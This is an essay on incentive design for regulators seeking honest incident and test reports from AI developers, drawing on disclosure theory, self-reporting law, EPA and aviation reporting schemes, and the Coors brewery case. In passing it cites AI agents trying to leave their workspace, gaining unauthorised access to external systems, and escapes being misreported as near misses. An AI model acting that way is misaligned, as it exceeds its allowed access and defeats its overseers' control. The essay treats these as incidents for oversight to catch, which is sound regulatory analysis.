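If the disclosure cost *d* falls over time, bad news will tend to come out late. Zhu mentions this in the slides *Verrecchia (1983)* as a possible link between the theory and delays in financial reporting. Details of a training method may be valuable in March but common knowledge by September. If *d* falls from 0.15 to 0.05 over those six months, the cut-off falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and developers between those levels report six months late. A regulator could bring these reports forward by accepting sensitive evidence in confidence, which would lower *d* from the start.

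How much a developer loses by disclosing may also depend on the finding. A test result showing that a new training method is unusually safe could help every rival that copies the method. Smith describes models in which such good news attracts competitors. In one of them, by Wagenhofer (1990), there are equilibria in which companies disclose only moderate values. If AI developers behaved this way, the safest and the most dangerous would both stay silent, and a regulator that assumed the worst about silence would penalise the safest developers too.

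### Claims that the regulator can partly verify

So far the developer has been able to hide a finding but not alter it. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, allow more general limits on lying. For each true signal *t*, the developer can claim any signal in a set that includes *t* without being caught. They show that the revelation principle still holds if these sets are nested, which is the transitivity condition described earlier.

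The principle's proof shows why. Suppose that under an existing scheme, a developer with signal *t′* claims *t″*. The truthful version responds to an honest report of *t′* as the old scheme responded to a claim of *t″*. A developer with signal *t* that can pass for *t′* can now get that response by claiming *t′*. If the sets are nested, it could already have got that response under the old scheme by claiming *t″*, and it chose not to. If they are not nested, that response was unavailable to it under the old scheme, and the truthful version makes it available.

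Hiding documents satisfies the condition. If one developer can pass for a second by hiding some documents, and the second can pass for a third by hiding more, then the first can pass for the third by hiding all of them. Small falsifications may not satisfy it. Suppose inspectors notice errors in a reported failure rate only when they exceed 10 percentage points. A developer with a rate of 30% can claim 20%, and one with a rate of 20% can claim 10%, but the developer with a rate of 30% cannot claim 10%, so the principle can fail.

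In the example with uncertain findings, developers can only hide what they find, so a truthful scheme with the same outcomes must exist. At q = 0.9, the regulator can promise to treat silence and any disclosed finding below 0.24 as if they were a finding of 0.24. A developer whose finding is 0.05 then loses nothing by disclosing it. The regulator takes the same precautions as before, but it now learns which systems are dangerous and can warn others about the flaw.

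The regulator will find its promise hard to keep. Once a developer has admitted to 0.05, the regulator would like to treat it as 0.05. Once everyone with a finding has disclosed it, the regulator would like to treat the remaining silent developers as average. Developers that expect either change will go back to hiding their worst results. Even developers that trust the regulator are only indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the scheme would need a small reward to cover the cost of preparing the evidence.

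### Making silence harder to explain

If every developer must log specified events, such as an agent's attempts to leave its workspace, the regulator knows that a record exists, so a developer's silence no longer leaves open the possibility that it has none. The same applies to test results if the rule names the tests and sets a date for them, since a developer might otherwise choose not to run them.

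Requiring every developer to report each quarter, even when it has found nothing, also makes silence easier to notice. When developers report only after an incident, most are silent most of the time, so one more silence attracts no attention. With scheduled reports, a missing report is itself a breach, so a developer with a bad result must either disclose it or falsely state that it found nothing. That statement is still an unchecked claim unless evidence accompanies it. Numbering log entries in sequence and registering tests before they begin would help the regulator notice gaps, bringing the scheme closer to Milgrom's assumption that the regulator can tell when a report is incomplete.

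A moderate increase in *q* may not reduce the number of hidden findings. In the example, the share of developers hiding a finding is 21% at *q* = 0.5 and 22% at *q* = 0.9, because more developers have a finding to hide, which offsets the fall in the cut-off. The regulator still makes better decisions because it is less generous to silent developers.

A regulator might instead be tempted to treat every silence as the worst case. This would bring out every finding at any *q*, but it would also impose the heaviest precautions on developers that really have nothing to show. Suppose the regulator's loss is the square of the error in its estimate. If it announces that it will treat silence as safety *y*, developers with findings below *y* stay silent, and its expected loss is

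(1 − q)(y² − y + 1/3) + qy³/3.

Setting the rate of change to zero gives qy² + 2(1 − q)y − (1 − q) = 0, the equation already solved for *T*. The regulator therefore cannot improve on the sceptical but fair reading of silence by announcing a harsher one. The table shows the loss from the harsher reading. With no reports, the loss would be 0.083.

| Chance that a finding exists | Loss if silence counts as *T* | Loss if silence counts as 0 |
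|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 |

At q = 0.5, assuming the worst about a silent developer is twice as bad as having no reports. At q = 0.99, it is only slightly worse than the best rule, and it leads developers to disclose every finding. A regulator that considers a missed danger worse than an unnecessary restriction would start assuming the worst at a lower q. Logging and scheduled tests should therefore come before a legal presumption that missing evidence is bad evidence. That presumption would count fully against the few developers that still have no finding, so the rule should give them time to run the missing test before it applies.

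## Audits, fines and leniency for those who report

A developer can sign a statement that it has had no incidents. A false statement is risky only if the regulator sometimes audits developers that report nothing and punishes those it catches. The regulator can also charge a lower fine to a developer that comes forward first. The two tools depend on each other, because a developer weighs the discounted fine against the full fine and its chance of getting caught.

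### When owning up is cheaper than hiding

Let *p* be the chance that the regulator finds a concealed incident, *s* the sanction if it does, and *r* the sanction after a self-report. A developer that cares only about its average costs expects to lose *r* by reporting and *ps* by staying silent. It therefore reports if

r ≤ ps.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, build their theory of self-reporting on this condition. If s is $100 million and p is 0.2, silence costs the developer $20 million on average, so it will report for any fine up to $20 million, which is a discount of at least 80%. At exactly $20 million it is indifferent, so a cautious regulator would charge slightly less. A 50% discount would persuade only developers that put their chance of getting caught at 50% or more. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often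 modest even when the chance of punishment is well below one.

An 80% discount for reporting leaves deterrence unchanged. Suppose skipping a safeguard leads to an incident 10% of the time. Without leniency, a developer that skips it faces an expected fine of 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million = $2 million, so it skips the safeguard if that saves more than $2 million. With r = $20 million, the expected fine is 0.1 × $20 million, which is also $2 million. If the regulator cut r to $10 million, developers would still report, but the expected fine would fall to $1 million and more of them would skip the safeguard. The best r is therefore the highest one at which developers still report, which is r = ps.

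The regulator also needs fewer audits. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have had an incident. Without self-reporting, the regulator audits a fifth of all developers, so it carries out 20 audits and on average catches six developers and collects $600 million. With r = 20, all 30 come forward and pay the same $600 million in total. The regulator then audits a fifth of the other 70, so it carries out 14 audits instead of 20 and knows about 30 incidents instead of six. Developers that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking a larger fine.

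Those 14 audits find nothing, since every developer with an incident has already reported it. A regulator short of money will be tempted to cancel them, but if developers expect that, p drops to zero and they stop reporting. The audits are even harder to defend if auditors make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if audits sometimes find incidents that never happened, everyone punished for a false report is innocent, because all the guilty have confessed. Overlooking real incidents also weakens the scheme. If auditors miss a quarter of them, silence costs only 0.2 × 0.75 × 100 = $15 million, and r has to fall to that level.

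The condition *r* ≤ *ps* does not depend on what other developers do, so the scheme is strategy-proof if the regulator fixes *p*, *s* and *r* in advance. The scheme loses this property if the regulator fixes its staff instead of its audit rate, because each report then lowers the other developers' chance of being audited. Suppose the regulator has enough staff for 20 audits a year, and processing a self-report takes half as much work as an audit. If 29 of the 30 developers report, the staff have time for about five audits among the remaining 71 developers. The thirtieth then has a less than 8% chance of being caught, so it prefers to stay silent.

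Malik (1993) studied self-reporting independently of Kaplow and Shavell. According to *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021), both analyses show that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance at a lower cost.

### Which reports to check

Developers can also admit to an incident but understate it. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several grades of harm, with a different fine and a different chance of audit for each grade. Let r_max be the fine for reporting the worst grade, r_j the fine for reporting grade *j*, and *s* the most that a developer can pay in total. The cheapest audit rate that keeps everyone honest is

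p_j = (r_max − r_j) / (s − r_j).

With s = 100 and fines of 0, 5 and 20 for reporting no incident, a minor one and a severe one, a developer that has had a severe incident faces these costs, in millions of dollars:

| Report | Fine on reporting | Chance of an audit | Expected cost after a severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 20% | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |
| Minor | 5 | 15.8% | 5 + 0.158 × 95 = 20 |
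| Severe | 20 | 0% | 20 |

A developer gains nothing by understating an incident. If the incident is minor, the developer pays 5 for reporting it truthfully and expects to pay 20 if it reports no incident. The regulator audits developers most often when they report nothing. It never audits those that report a severe incident, because no developer would falsely claim one in order to pay the highest fine.

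The same pattern appears in Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, in which a lender can learn a borrower's income only by paying for an inspection. The lender asks for a fixed repayment and inspects only if the borrower says it cannot repay. In both settings, the reports to check are those that would get the sender easier treatment. A developer that reclassifies an agent's escape as a near miss should therefore still face a real chance of an audit by the AI regulator.

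Processing reports costs money too, and for trivial events it may cost more than it saves. Each self-report saves the regulator an audit it would have carried out with probability *p*, but creates paperwork in cases it would otherwise never have seen. If an audit costs $100,000 and handling a confession costs $50,000, then at *p* = 0.2 each report saves the regulator $20,000 on audits on average but adds $40,000 in paperwork, since the regulator would have handled only 20% of these cases anyway. It might still want the report for what it could learn from it, but enforcement savings would not justify asking for it.

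### When a report costs more than the fine

The fine may be the smallest part of what a developer loses. If a report triggers a pause that costs *K*, the developer bears that cost for certain by reporting, but only with probability *p* by hiding. The condition becomes

r + K ≤ p(s + K), or r ≤ ps − (1 − p)K.

With the $40 million pause from the earlier examples, the right-hand side is 20 − 32 = −12. Even waiving the whole fine is not enough, so the regulator would have to pay the developer $12 million to report. Bad publicity also discourages reporting if it hurts a company that confesses as much as one that gets caught.

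The regulator could instead waive the fine and raise either *s* to $160 million or *p* to about 29%. It could also pay developers the $12 million. That would not tempt them to invent incidents, because an invented one would still bring a $40 million pause. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that rewards for honesty could in theory improve their scheme, but note that such rewards are contrary to actual practice. A government would probably find it hard to explain paying companies after their systems had caused harm.

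Raising *s* costs the regulator less than raising *p*, since a larger fine needs no extra inspectors. In the model, the regulator therefore sets the sanction for concealment as high as possible. In practice the law or the developer's wealth limits the sanction, and some AI statutes do cap fines. If the cap is $1 million and the pause costs $40 million, a developer whose fine is waived if it reports will do so only if its chance of getting caught is above 40/41, or nearly 98%. A start-up with $10 million in the bank is in a similar position when facing a $100 million fine, because it cannot lose more than it has.

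Personal penalties can go beyond these limits. Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening prison for concealment makes self-reporting cheaper to enforce, and that nobody goes to prison if the threat works and audits are accurate. The person who signs a false report may therefore be easier to deter than the company, but a mistaken audit could then send an innocent signatory to prison.

### Developers that are hard to catch

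A developer can also lower *p* by making evidence harder to find. It might keep logs for the shortest legal period or move sensitive discussions from email to phone calls. Suppose this costs $6 million and cuts *p* from 0.2 to 0.1. Hiding the incident then has an expected cost of 6 + 0.1 × 100 = $16 million, so a $20 million fine for a reported incident is too high to make reporting the cheaper choice.

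The regulator can respond by lowering r to $16 million. That does not weaken deterrence any further, since an incident already costs a developer $16 million if it conceals the incident. But the developer now pays the full amount as a fine instead of spending $6 million of it on concealment. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) summarises a model by Innes (2001) in which self-reporting likewise reduces spending on avoidance, which lets the government achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement.

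Some developers are hard to catch even if they do nothing to hide an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to external systems. The victims of such a break-in may notice it and complain, but when an agent misbehaves only on the developer's own servers, nobody outside the company may ever know.

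Suppose half of all developers have a p of 0.1 and the other half a p of 0.3. The average is 0.2, so a regulator that looks only at averages would set r at $20 million. Developers in the first group expect to lose $10 million by hiding an incident, so they hide it, while those in the second expect to lose $30 million, so they report it. The table shows what happens at three levels of r if each group has ten incidents.

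| Fine for reporting ($ million) | Hard to catch (p = 0.1) | Easy to catch (p = 0.3) | Incidents the regulator learns of, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Report and pay 10 | Report and pay 10 | 20 |
| 20 | Hide and expect to pay 10 | Report and pay 20 | 11 |
| 30 | Hide and expect to pay 10 | Report and pay 30 | 11 |

The fine based on the average is a poor choice because it brings in no more reports than a fine of $30 million and gives an unnecessary discount to developers that are easy to catch. That leaves a choice between a fine of $10 million, which reveals every incident but weakens deterrence for half of the industry, and one of $30 million, which keeps deterrence but leaves nine incidents unknown. The regulator could also move its auditors towards developers whose incidents leave no outside witnesses. If this raised p for those developers to 0.2, a fine of $20 million would get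 every developer to report.

The chance of discovery can change after the incident as well. A developer with a p of 0.1 may hide its incident until a journalist's questions raise p to 0.5, and then report it. If r is still $20 million, the developer pays no more for having waited. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount should be large when the authorities have little evidence against the person confessing and small when they already have a lot. The right discount is s(1 − p), which falls from $90 million to $50 million as p rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A rule that ends leniency once an investigation has begun is a crude version of the same idea.

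### Early repair as a reason for leniency

Leniency may be worthwhile even if it saves no audits. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) studies violations whose damage the company can still limit. In his model, companies that report a violation always clean up when doing so is worth the cost, while those that hide one clean up only if the authority catches them.

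Suppose a leak of customer data will do another $50 million of harm unless the developer spends $5 million to stop it. If the developer hides the leak and p is 0.2, the expected cost to society is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 50 = $41 million. If it reports and repairs the leak at once, the cost is $5 million. The regulator might accept somewhat weaker deterrence to save that $36 million. It must also account for the developer's repair bill, which enters the condition in the same way as *K*. The developer will report only if r + 5 is no more than 0.2 × (100 + 5) = 21, so the highest fine that still encourages reporting falls from $20 million to $16 million.

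For AI systems, the value of leniency depends on who has to make the repair. A developer can often patch its own model without telling anyone, and would do so if the fault was costing it money. Leniency adds little in that case. It matters more when customers have to change stolen passwords or when other developers use the same faulty tool, because they cannot act until somebody tells them.

Lenient treatment of companies that confess can also make them less careful beforehand. Rablen and Samuel credit Innes with recognising that compliance may fall when a regulator introduces self-reporting. They study markets with only a few companies, which are closer to frontier AI than the crowded markets of earlier models. The reporting condition stays the same, but the regulator may choose a different audit rate once it no longer has to audit those who confess. Whether compliance then rises or falls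 depends on the number of competitors and on whether larger companies cost more to audit. In their model, society is better off with self-reporting either way, because any loss of compliance comes with lower enforcement costs.

### What companies told the EPA

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to waive fines for companies that reported their own violations. Stafford lists the nine conditions that the agency's Audit Policy sets for a full waiver. Among other things, the company must find the violation through its own systematic checks, disclose it within 21 days and before the agency announces an inspection, and correct it within 60 days. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious harm or that the company found through monitoring required by law.

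The EPA waives only the punitive part of the fine. The company still has to pay whatever it saved by breaking the rule, since otherwise it could profit by breaking the rule and then reporting itself. If *x* is the punitive share of the full fine, a company that reports pays r = (1 − x)s, and the condition r ≤ ps becomes x ≥ 1 − p, which doesn't depend on the size of the fine. At p = 0.2, reporting costs no more than the expected fine for staying silent only if at least 80% of the full fine is punitive.

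In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2002), Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues derive this condition and use it to help explain what companies reported. They coded the EPA's case files on self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999 and compared them with the agency's ordinary cases.

| | Self-reported | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
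| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

The average fine, before any reduction for reporting, was $5,674 per self-reported violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's administrative cases and $527,236 in its civil court cases. Self-reported violations also drew lower fines than administrative cases under the same law, except under the Clean Air Act, which had only four self-reported cases. The published version, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), still concludes that the typical self-reported violation is relatively minor.

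Many of the violations that the EPA publicised came from one case, in which the telephone company GTE confessed to 600 violations. Of these, 511 were failures to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid. GTE had saved only $52,264 by breaking the rules, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, so it gained from reporting if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 2%. A factory that had saved millions by not treating its waste water would have gained only if it thought its chance of getting caught was much higher. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation fully, because few files separated the punitive part of the fine from the rest. In five of seven other cases where the files did, the savings were 2% of the fine or less.

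They also consider the possibility that some companies confessed to minor violations to keep the agency busy and distract it from major ones. The data cannot show whether this happened. An AI developer could try the same thing by sending the regulator hundreds of accurate reports about trivial failures while leaving out a serious one.

Few facilities used the policy. According to Stafford, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities that the EPA regulated disclosed violations in 2005. The EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000 that year, or about 2%. Among disclosures from 2001 to 2005 for which the EPA recorded the penalty reduction, 97% ended with no penalty. In an earlier study of compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the policy, Stafford found no significant evidence that the federal policy had changed overall compliance.

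Leniency can also mean fewer inspections in future. Stafford models an agency that puts companies with bad records on a target list and inspects them more often. In her numerical example, it inspects 25% of the listed companies each period and 5% of the others. A listed company has a 20% chance of getting off the list after a clean inspection and an 80% chance after disclosing an accidental spill. The reward for disclosure makes companies more willing to look for spills, repair them and report them. But some companies that used to control their pollution to stay off the list stop doing so, because getting off it is now easier. A company might also want to report a spill that never happened, so Stafford assumes a penalty for fraudulent reports large enough to prevent this.

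Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported themselves. Those companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short judge that the lighter treatment was deserved. In an earlier version of the paper, they found strong evidence that facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal pollution events after self-reporting, but no such evidence for facilities with worse records. If an AI regulator relaxed its audits of every developer that reported itself, it would also relax them for developers with poor records, whose self-reports may not be a sign of improvement.

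### Partial and complete immunity

American states offered different kinds of leniency, some of them going further than the EPA, so researchers can compare milder and stronger forms. Some states gave companies *privilege*, which stops the authorities from using a company's internal audit documents as evidence against it. Others reduced the punitive fine, much as the EPA did, and some gave complete immunity from penalties for violations that companies reported and corrected.

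Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, followed 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. They compared toxic emissions and clean-air inspections under the different laws, controlling for fixed differences between industries and states and for changes over time. The table gives their estimates from models that group the laws into these three types. For emissions, the first figure comes from a model of emission levels and the second from a model that also accounts for the previous year's emissions.

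| State law | Toxic emissions | Government inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege for internal audits | 15.7% or 8.1% lower | 5–15% lower |
| Reduced fines | Lower, but not always significantly | 5–10% lower |
| Complete immunity | 11.7% or 4.5% higher | 7–17% higher |

These results fit the theory fairly well. Complete immunity sets r close to zero, which meets the reporting condition but removes the fine as an incentive to prevent violations. A reduced fine preserves some of that incentive. Privilege may work by encouraging companies to look for problems, which is separate from whether they report what they find.

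The study includes relatively few states that help to separate the effects of immunity and privilege. Twenty of the 22 states with complete immunity also had privilege, and only four had privilege without any immunity. In a state with both laws, the estimated effects on emissions largely cancel out, leaving a net fall of about 4%. Another weakness is that the emissions figures come from the companies' own reports to the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register. If a law changed how honestly companies filled in those forms, the change in reporting would look like a change in pollution.

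### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation authorities encourage reporting more by protecting the people who report than by discounting fines. In the United States, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, pays for the system but does not receive the names of those who report. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to a public database, and returns a dated slip to the sender as proof of filing.

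The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that they filed within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

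A pilot who reports to NASA does not reveal the violation to the FAA, so the chance that the FAA finds it stays at *p*. Reporting reduces the pilot's expected loss from *ps* to nearly zero. If we ignore the effort of filling in the form, reporting is the better choice for any *p* above zero, so even pilots who are unlikely to be caught have a reason to report. The insurance excludes deliberate violations and repeat offenders because covering everything would weaken deterrence.

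Reporters can be candid because the way the authorities treat them does not depend on their answers. The same would be true if every report led to a pause of the same length. The reports can reveal confusing runway signs or badly designed checklists, but a regulator could not use a similar system for AI to decide which company's model to pause.

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 makes aviation incident reporting mandatory and restricts how authorities and employers may use the reports. Pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national aviation authority. Authorities store the reports in a shared European database without personal details. They may use the information to improve safety but not to attribute blame or liability. Member states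 may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of their reports. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care.

These rules mainly protect individuals, while an AI incident report usually comes from a company. An airline pilot who reports a missed instruction does not normally ground the fleet, so *K* is small for the pilot. Pilots also have a strong interest in learning about other pilots' mistakes, since they are on board when things go wrong. A developer may face a pause that costs $40 million and bear little of the harm from an incident. The European model could still help, because employees of AI companies might tell their managers about more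 problems if they did not fear for their jobs, but the managers would then have to decide whether to report those problems.

### More reports and truer reports

A rise in the number of reports is weak evidence that developers have become more honest. Suppose that reports increase from 20 a year to 60 after a regulator introduces leniency. If there were 100 incidents in both years, the share that developers report has risen from 20% to 60%. But if leniency made them careless and incidents rose from 100 to 300, they still report only 20%. The additional 40 reports might also all concern trivial failures, like most of GTE's. NASA warns users of the ASRS database that they cannot use it to infer how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

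An AI regulator could learn more by auditing some developers at random, including those that have already reported, and checking which of the incidents it found had been reported. If auditors found ten serious incidents and developers had reported two of them, the estimated reporting rate for serious incidents would be 20%, though ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The regulator would lose some of the savings that Kaplow and Shavell promise, because it would be auditing developers that had already reported, but it could see whether developers were reporting serious incidents as readily as minor ones.

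Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report. Leaving the pause aside, suppose that publicity costs a developer $30 million whether it confesses or gets caught. It reports only if r, the fine for a reported incident, satisfies r + 30 ≤ 0.2 × (100 + 30) = 26. Even if the regulator waived that fine completely, reporting would cost the developer $4 million more than it expects to lose by hiding the incident. If the regulator keeps confessions secret but publishes the names of developers it catches hiding incidents, the developer will report for any fine up to $26 million. The regulator can therefore replace the lost publicity with a higher fine and keep deterrence the same.

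The public still loses information. Customers cannot avoid a developer with a bad record if they do not know about it, and victims may not learn whom to sue. Voters cannot tell whether the regulator acted on the reports it received. In a tipsheet on the EPA's policy, the Society of Environmental Journalists asked whether it is acceptable to shield potentially serious pollution problems from the public.

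Removing names works less well as a compromise in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a useful description of an incident may be enough to identify the company. The regulator could instead publish a full account after a year. If the delay cut the cost of publicity from $30 million to $10 million, developers would still report even with fines as high as $16 million. The regulator could also require developers to tell affected customers at once, though some of those customers will talk to the press.

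Secrecy also depends on the regulator's computer security. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that incident reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its confidential report will leak and cost it the full $30 million, the highest fine it will accept falls from $26 million to $23 million.

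## When a duty to report discourages testing

Every rule so far, like the definition of strategy-proofness, starts with a developer that already knows about its incident. But developers partly choose what they know. A developer that never searches its agents' logs for break-outs can truthfully sign a statement that it knows of none. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting leaves out this kind of strategic ignorance because, as Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, the people in it know about all their violations without having to investigate.

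### Whether to look

Suppose a developer's logs contain an incident it has not noticed with probability π. A search costs *c* and always finds the incident if there is one. Finding it allows early repair, which is worth *B* to the developer. Assume for now that the chance of discovery *p* and the sanction *s* are the same whether the developer hid the incident or never knew about it. As before, *r* is the sanction after a self-report.

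A developer that does not search expects to pay πps. One that searches and reports what it finds expects to pay c + π(r − B). It therefore searches if

π(ps − r + B) ≥ c.

The last section recommended r = ps, the highest fine at which developers still report. At that fine the first two terms cancel, leaving πB ≥ c. A developer that plans to hide whatever it finds faces the same condition, so the discount gives developers no extra reason to search. Suppose s = $100 million, p = 0.2, r = $20 million, π = 10%, B = $5 million and c = $1 million. The search costs $1 million and leads to repairs worth $500,000 on average, so the developer does not search.

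To change its mind, the regulator has to leave a gap between *r* and *ps* that covers the rest of the cost:

r ≤ ps − (c/π − B).

Here c/π is $10 million, so *r* has to fall to $15 million, which does not weaken deterrence. A developer that skipped a safeguard, and so has the 10% risk, now expects to pay $1 million for the search and 0.1 × (15 − 5) = $1 million in fines net of repairs. The total is $2 million, the same as if it had not searched. Skipping the safeguard would become cheaper only if the fine fell below $15 million.

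Authorities may also punish a company less if it did not know about an incident. *Carrots over Sticks* (Volokh 1997) describes a letter in which American prosecutors explained that they often need a company's records to show the knowledge and intent that justify criminal charges. A company that never looked for problems has fewer such records. If *u* is the sanction for an incident the developer never knew about, the condition becomes π(pu − r + B) ≥ c. The table, in millions of dollars, keeps the other figures the same.

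| Sanction for an unknown incident | Net gain from searching when r = 20 | Highest *r* at which the developer searches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | 15 |
| 40 | −1.7 | 3 |
| 0 | −2.5 | −5 (a payment to the developer) |

With a sanction of $40 million for ignorance, the developer would turn down even a free search, which would lose it $700,000 on average.

Searching may also make an incident easier for others to discover. Pfaff and Sanchirico mention disgruntled employees, subpoenaed staff and documents sent to the authorities in unmarked envelopes. Suppose a search raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.4. A regulator could then charge up to $40 million for a self-report and still hear from every developer that had searched. But few would search, because they would lose an average of 0.1 × (40 − 20 − 5) = $1.5 million, plus the cost of the search. One solution, from Pfaff and Sanchirico's earlier theoretical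 work, is to lower the fine to the extent that the regulator relied on the company's own audit.

If a report triggers a pause, developers that refuse to lie have an especially strong reason not to look for incidents. With a $40 million pause and no fine for reporting, an honest developer loses $40 million if it finds an incident. If it doesn't look, that incident has an expected cost of 0.2 × (100 + 40) = $28 million. Even after counting the $5 million gain from repairing the fault, a free search loses the developer $700,000 on average. A dishonest developer could search, repair the fault and say nothing. Threatening the person who signs a false report with prison may therefore prevent false reports by discouraging developers from searching.

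### Compulsory and voluntary disclosure

Economists noticed this problem in markets where sellers can test their own products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reach the paradoxical result that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, say that this result assumes testing is free, but that a similar result holds when testing is cheap.

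Suppose a test costs the equivalent of 0.05 on the earlier safety scale, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If developers must disclose any result and always obey, the regulator knows that a silent developer has not tested and estimates its safety at 0.5. Testing would also lead to an estimate of 0.5 on average, so no developer pays for a test.

Without the duty, a developer can show a good result and hide a bad one. If nobody else tested, this option would be worth 0.125 on average, because half of results would be above 0.5, by an average of 0.25. That exceeds the cost of the test, so developers test. As more of them do, silence looks worse and testing becomes more valuable. Eventually they all test, and the unravelling described earlier leads them to disclose. Each developer gets 0.45 on average after paying for the test, compared with 0.5 under the duty. Developers would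 therefore prefer compulsory disclosure, because it lets them prove that they haven't tested.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that the cost of testing varies between firms, so some silent firms are hiding bad results and others have not tested. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers everything firms know, but firms test less and so learn less. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more and report more good results, but they hide the bad ones. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

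Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure, because he finds that voluntary disclosure encourages too much information gathering. The disagreement is partly about what the information is for. If the developers in the example spend 0.05 each and nobody uses the results to make a system safer, their spending is wasted, and a rule that discourages it does some good.

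Bar-Gill and Porat trace Shavell's result to his assumption that buyer and seller are equally well informed before any test. They consider a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in a house, that there is water beneath the foundations. If she must disclose what a surveyor finds, she may prefer not to hire one, so that buyers cannot distinguish her from sellers with less to worry about. When the finding would allow repairs, the owners who most need a survey are the ones who avoid it. A developer whose engineers already distrust a model has the same reason to avoid testing it. Voluntary disclosure does not necessarily help, because the homeowner would hide bad news from the surveyor and the buyer could not act on it. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, compulsory disclosure is still better, but voluntary disclosure can be better when, for example, the seller can make repairs before the sale.

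These models apply better to safety tests than to searches for incidents, because a good test result can win customers or lighter precautions. A developer that searches its logs and finds nothing usually gains nothing. If the regulator gave the developer a benefit worth *G* for a clean search, the condition would become π(ps − r + B) + (1 − π)G ≥ c. At r = $20 million, a benefit of about $560,000 would be enough, but it would also reward developers for searching badly.

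Liability can do more to encourage testing. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under this rule, because consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. In the search model, if early repair prevents $40 million of harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for, liability raises *B* from $5 million to $45 million, and the search is worth $4.5 million on average. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer has the money to compensate them.

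### The Coors brewery

In 1992 the Colorado brewer Coors became the first major American brewery to study all its emissions of volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants. Official guidance described such emissions from brewing as negligible, and a Californian report had estimated them at about 42 tons for 20.7 million barrels of beer. Coors brewed about 20 million barrels a year and found nearly 850 tons, according to *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance* (1995), though Volokh gives 650 to 750 tons.

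Coors reported the result. In July 1993 the Colorado Department of Health fined it $1.05 million, the department's largest fine for air pollution. Of the 189 violations listed in the order, 156 were essentially missing paperwork for sources that, according to Volokh, nobody had known about before the study. Coors settled in February 1994 for a $100,000 fine plus $137,000 for what it had saved by not complying. It also agreed to cut its emissions, which meant spending millions on equipment.

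The study cost $1 million or $1.5 million, depending on the source. Even the lower figure is more than four times what Coors paid in the settlement. Other brewers could learn from the study without paying for it or being fined. The value of the information to the public was therefore much greater than *B*, the value to Coors of finding the problem early. A developer that finds a flaw common to many AI models may have the same complaint.

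The department replied that it had long suspected excess emissions from the brewery. It had issued permits in 1990 and 1991 on the understanding that Coors would analyse its emissions, so it did not regard the study as voluntary. If Coors did have to analyse its emissions, the case is weaker evidence about companies that can choose not to. The fine also did not end all testing at Coors. In October 1993 Air Pollution Testing, Inc. measured emissions from Coors's can-crushing equipment while a state official watched.

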